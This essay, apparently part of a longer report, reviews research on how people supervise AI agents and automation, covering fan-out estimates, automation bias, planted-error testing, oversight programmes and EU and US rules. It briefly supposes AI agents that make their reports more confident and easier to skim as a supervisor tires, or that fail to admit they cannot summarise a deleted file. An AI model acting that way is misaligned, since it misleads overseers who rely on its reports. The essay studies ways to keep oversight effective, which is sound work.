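A machine can work under different arrangements for different tasks. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats authority as specific to each action, so an agent might have broad freedom over routine, reversible steps but need stronger authorisation for costly ones. Suppose that 10 of the invoice agent's 200 payments an hour go to new suppliers. If only those need approval, the supervisor can spend three minutes on each and have half an hour left to watch the rest.

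### How many machines can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers estimate this number, which they call fan-out, from two times. If a machine can work acceptably without attention for a time NT, and each intervention takes a time IT, one person can look after about

N = NT / IT + 1

machines. With agents that run for 12 minutes and then need three minutes of help, she could supervise five.

The formula assumes that she attends to each machine as soon as it needs her. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time that simulated drones spent waiting because the operator was busy, was working out what a drone needed or hadn't noticed that it needed help. The number of drones that one operator was predicted to handle fell by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness caused most of the delay. Even under management by exception, where drones need fewer interventions, the predicted number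 fell by 36%. If the same reductions applied to the five agents, one person could supervise three of them at best and perhaps only one.

Even the corrected formula probably overestimates how many AI agents one person can supervise, because it counts only the help a machine needs to keep working. It misses errors that don't stop the agent, such as paying the wrong supplier. Nobody seems to have established a safe number of agents per supervisor, so an employer would have to find it by measuring how many errors people catch at different workloads.

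### Handing the task back

The short spells of manual control that Bainbridge recommended for preserving skills may also restore attention. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. During the first 40 minutes, they caught few of the system's failures. Some then watched the engines themselves for ten minutes and afterwards detected significantly more of the system's failures than before. This worked whether everyone in a group got the task back or only those who had been monitoring poorly.

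Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the participants were probably paying more attention. Parasuraman and colleagues followed them for only about 40 more minutes. An office could easily copy the idea by having a clerk process, say, every twentieth invoice from scratch, but no one knows how often she would need to do it.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies in which people or software shifted tasks during the work. Safety-related results, such as detecting critical events and recovering from failures, improved modestly (g = 0.30, 95% CI 0.05 to 0.55). Some comparisons were with fixed automation and others with manual work, so this average doesn't measure how much an already automated workplace would gain. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long run.

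The benefits were smallest and least consistent when a drop in the person's performance triggered the change. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about being "taken over" when they falter. However, a performance trigger worked well in the 1996 experiment. There, the poor monitors got work back instead of losing it, which may be easier to accept and certainly gives more practice.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the answer

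Adding a co-pilot didn't reduce errors in Skitka's study, but the co-pilot and pilot shared an automated aid. A second reviewer could instead work from the raw evidence without knowing what the machine proposed. The nearest test comes from Dutch breast screening, where Elisabeth Klompenhouwer and colleagues reported in 2015 that the programme caught a larger share of cancers when the second radiologist didn't know the first one's decision. The hidden decision there was a colleague's, so it is only a reasonable guess that hiding a machine's proposal would help in the same way.

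The arrangement is expensive. Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a machine that is right in 95% of them and a blind reviewer who is right in 85%, with independent mistakes. They disagree in

1,000 × (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) = 185

cases. These include 42 or 43 of the machine's 50 errors, which is an excellent catch. But the machine is right in about 77% of the disagreements, so a third person has to sort them out, and she will make the overall result worse if she sides with the human reviewer too readily.

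A reviewer who answers before seeing the machine's answer could still abandon a correct answer if she is allowed to revise it afterwards, as people in the heart-sound trial often did. So her first answer should stay on the record, and whoever settles a disagreement between her and the machine should perhaps not know which answer came from the machine. A hospital or bank that can't afford this for every case could do it for the most serious cases and a random sample.

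### What the supervisor answers for

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with the same kind of flight task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their work.

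Mosier and colleagues found no such difference when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so the experiment may have added little accountability. The student results therefore apply more to workplaces where nobody currently looks at a reviewer's decisions than to cockpits.

Employers can also hold people accountable for how they decide. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review of accountability research that people think more carefully when they expect to justify their reasoning, and when they don't know what answer their audience wants. This approach is appealing when errors are rare, because a clerk who sees one wrong payment a month may catch or miss it by luck. Her manager can still check whether she opened the original invoices for large payments, though she may learn to open them without reading them.

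If people must explain in writing why they overrode the machine, but not why they agreed with it, accountability pushes them towards agreement. An employer who wants honest judgments would ask for reasons in a random sample of both overrides and agreements.

### Training on real failures

Telling people that a machine can fail has surprisingly little effect. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also twice failed to raise an alarm during training, and they learned afterwards which faults they had overlooked.

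In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then did not report the tenth. That fault was missed by 80% of the students who had only heard about failures, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The students who had experienced failures had also been looking up more information while everything seemed normal, about 19 items a minute compared with 14.

The advantage was gone three faults later, when the aid stayed silent again and the groups missed the fault about equally often (22% and 18%). The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. So the training mainly prevented the first miss, which is a small gain in a simulator but could be an important one in a power plant or a hospital.

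Experiencing silent failures in training did not help students catch wrong advice. The last fault came with a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the training failures were wrong diagnoses. Those students checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid reported nothing. People seem to learn which function of a machine to distrust, so training has to include each kind of failure they may meet.

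Checking also didn't guarantee a good decision. About one in five of the students who followed the false diagnosis had first looked up all the information that proved it wrong. The two groups had only 23 students in total, and the test took place on the same day as the training, so it isn't known how long the effect lasts.

#### Explaining the errors

A briefing can work if it is specific. In the second experiment with the flight aid, Skitka gave students one of three briefings. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another heard that they must. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are, how they arise and how to avoid them.

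| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here is why people go wrong | 2.59 |

Neither the order to check nor the word "Verify", which appeared beside every directive for half of the students, had a significant effect by itself. The explanation reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Students who had heard it still followed 43% of the wrong directives, so the finding is consistent with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

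#### Learning to work with an agent

The National Academies committee lists three kinds of training with consistently positive results in human teams: practising a procedure, learning one another's jobs, and practising under unexpected disruptions. Researchers have more recently begun to ask whether these work as well when a team member is a machine. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) addresses this question by studying how efficiently people can learn the teamwork skills needed to work with AI agents.

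*The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* describes an experiment in which thirty teams of three flew a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One member of each team was a researcher's accomplice playing an autonomous agent. Teams that had practised coordinating with the agent photographed targets faster and overcame more of its failures. This is encouraging because overcoming a failure is close to what a supervisor has to do. But a person played the agent, and a real one may fail in ways an actor would not think of.

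Guidance seems to matter as much as practice time. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught people to do an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Those who got early guidance on when to use the partner's help formed much more robust teams than those who learned at their own pace. In a simulated surveillance mission with 60 people, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared reading about an AI teammate, training beside it and having no preparation. The most valuable information was how the agent made decisions and where it was strong or weak. A supervisor needs the same information to focus her limited checking time on cases where the agent is likely to be wrong.

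### Measuring override with planted errors

A company that has trained its supervisors still won't know whether they catch errors, because a good machine makes too few errors to test them. Airport security has the same problem, since almost no passenger carries a bomb, and it uses threat image projection to solve it. The X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, knife or explosive into the image of a real bag, and the screener has to flag it. The machine then shows that the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it.

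A company can do the same with an AI agent's proposals. Suppose three people review the invoice agent's payments. In one month, each sees 1,000 ordinary payments and 40 wrong ones that the company has planted and will block if a reviewer approves them. A later audit finds that 10 of the 1,000 ordinary payments were wrong too.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 32 of 40 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
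| Correct payments rejected | 20 of 990 (2%) | 5 of 990 (0.5%) | 198 of 990 (20%) |
| Average time per payment | 40 seconds | 6 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Hours per 1,000 payments | 11 | 1.7 | 25 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 payments | +60 | +25 | −108 |

The last row assumes that each reviewer catches real errors as often as planted ones, that a caught error earns 10 points and that a wrongly rejected payment loses one. Reviewer A then catches eight of the ten real errors, which earns 80 points, and loses 20 for wrongly rejected payments. A company that counted only catches would promote Reviewer C, who catches the most errors but also does the most damage. Reviewer B barely looks, but may still be the best value if the company has better uses for the nine hours she saves.

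Forty planted errors give only a rough measure of a reviewer's catch rate. Reviewer A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%, so the company can distinguish her from B but not from C on the month's results. With only the ten real errors, it could hardly have compared the reviewers at all.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the company plants only wrong amounts but the agent's real mistake is paying a fraudulent supplier, the catch rate measures the wrong skill. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors.

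Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people are better at spotting things they find often. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the invoice example, planting raises the share of wrong payments from 1% to almost 5%, so the measured catch rate is probably higher than it would be without the plants. This distorts a one-off test but is useful in a permanent programme, because the extra watchfulness also applies to real errors, though it may also lead to more false rejections.

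Judgment calls are harder to test because there is no error to plant. An organisation could use the method from the trial with 50 analysts and randomly choose which of two acceptable options the agent recommends. If people tend to choose whichever option it recommends, the agent is making the decisions. The two options must be equally acceptable, and the people involved should agree to such tests beforehand.

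### A programme for people who supervise agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose many measures to stop oversight from degrading the overseer. One is to plant errors, which they call canaries, for the overseer to catch. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining. They would test the AI agent the same way, for instance by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't.

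They also propose that software should slow the supervisor down at important moments, for example by asking what evidence would change her mind, and otherwise save her attention by grouping related actions into one review. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and have them practise the underlying task without AI. The person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from its approval, and her targets shouldn't reward volume.

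Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to watch how people review. A supervisor may no longer be reviewing if her review times fall while her approval rate stays the same, or if she stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also propose looking for agents whose reports become more confident and easier to skim as their supervisor tires. They admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could misuse the data, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures.

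The paper argues for these measures without testing them. Some have been tested elsewhere in a similar form.

| Proposal | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Record your own view first | Helped online workers resist wrong advice, but not physicians and medical students |
| Rotate between assisted and unassisted work | Ten minutes of manual monitoring improved detection for the rest of a simulated flight |
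| Learn which errors to expect | Students followed fewer wrong directives but overlooked as many events |
| Plant known errors | Airports use them to measure screeners; real failures in training prevented first misses |
| Group related actions into one review | No test with AI agents described by the paper |
| Separate the reviewer from whoever benefits | No test with AI agents described by the paper |
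| Track review time and requests for evidence | The paper introduces the second measure as new |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several measures together, because some of them, such as breaks and canaries, work even when the supervisor's judgment has already worsened. This is sensible, but a company that adopts ten measures at once won't learn which ones were worth the effort.

#### Will people adapt?

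They answer the objection that people will get used to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

The spacecraft experiment suggests that both sides are partly right. Students who had only heard about failures adapted after experiencing one, because they found out about it. In the heart-sound trial, the AI got steadily worse and most participants didn't notice. People probably adapt to failures they can see, which makes feedback more important than time.

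#### Are better tools enough?

Another objection is that better explanations, logs and interfaces will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom study them closely and that no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. The mixed results on transparency support them, although one tool, the side view, did help people with air traffic control experience. The evidence for organisational measures is no stronger than the evidence for tools, and there is none for several of those measures.

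#### Will alignment make supervisors unnecessary?

The third objection is that supervisors will become unnecessary as AI systems come to do what people want. The paper replies that this objection relies on future progress, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that perfect agents are unrealistic because different people want different things.

This doesn't fully answer the strongest form of the objection, because an agent can be imperfect and still pass the break-even point, after which case-by-case review does harm. A company that measures its reviewers as in the invoice example can find out whether its agent has reached that point.

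### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

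These duties cover most of the steps of an override, but the one about bias is the weakest. Skitka's results suggest that awareness can reduce commission errors but may not reduce omission errors, and that telling people to check has little effect. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or time per case, so a provider could formally comply with a warning, a manual and a stop button, and an employer could then give the trained overseer 400 decisions a day.

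For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Requiring separate checks is sensible, because adding a second crew member helped little in the flight experiments. But both people start from the match the machine proposed, so they may still make the same mistake.

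Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since that month, had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Providers could use the delay to test whether their overseers catch errors, though Article 14 doesn't spell out such a test.

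An older rule, in the EU's data protection law, already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Regulators have long said that adding a token human reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from this rule, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In the terms used for human-AI teams, the court based its ruling on the agency's effective authority rather than the lender's formal authority.

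#### Judgment over the use of force

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The US government has explained that "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators, controls they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

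Those last requirements address the kind of mode confusion that led the second Patriot to fire. They do less for the problem in Minab, because the directive governs weapons and doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a human officer, even if that software in practice determines what the officer considers. A rule about who may fire also can't ensure that anyone checks the date of a record.

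### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, since a human is supposedly there to catch the mistakes, and that they shift blame from the agency and the vendor to the frontline official.

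An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, fits the first part of his argument. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair and others used one that discriminated. Both groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override.

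Better guidance may not be enough, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Suppose a system recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees ten of each would expect five recommended men and four recommended women, which looks perfectly fair. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, someone would need to compare about

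7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 384

men with as many women. An auditor with the company's records can do that in an afternoon, while the recruiter can't do it at all, however much authority she has to reject a recommendation. A law that relies on her to prevent discrimination has given the task to the wrong person.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to institutions. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Under such a rule, an employer would include results like those in the invoice table in its application instead of keeping them private.

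The proposal has a drawback that Green tends to understate. Some systems improve results even though nobody can show that people catch their errors, and the decisions they replace may never have faced a comparable test. AI-supported breast screening found more cancers than two human readers did, regardless of whether people catch the tumours that the software overlooks. An agency that had to prove effective override before starting might have kept the worse method for years. It would be more consistent to ask for evidence of how well people and machine perform together, compared with what they replace. Proof of human override would then be required only where the agency relies on override as a safeguard, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.
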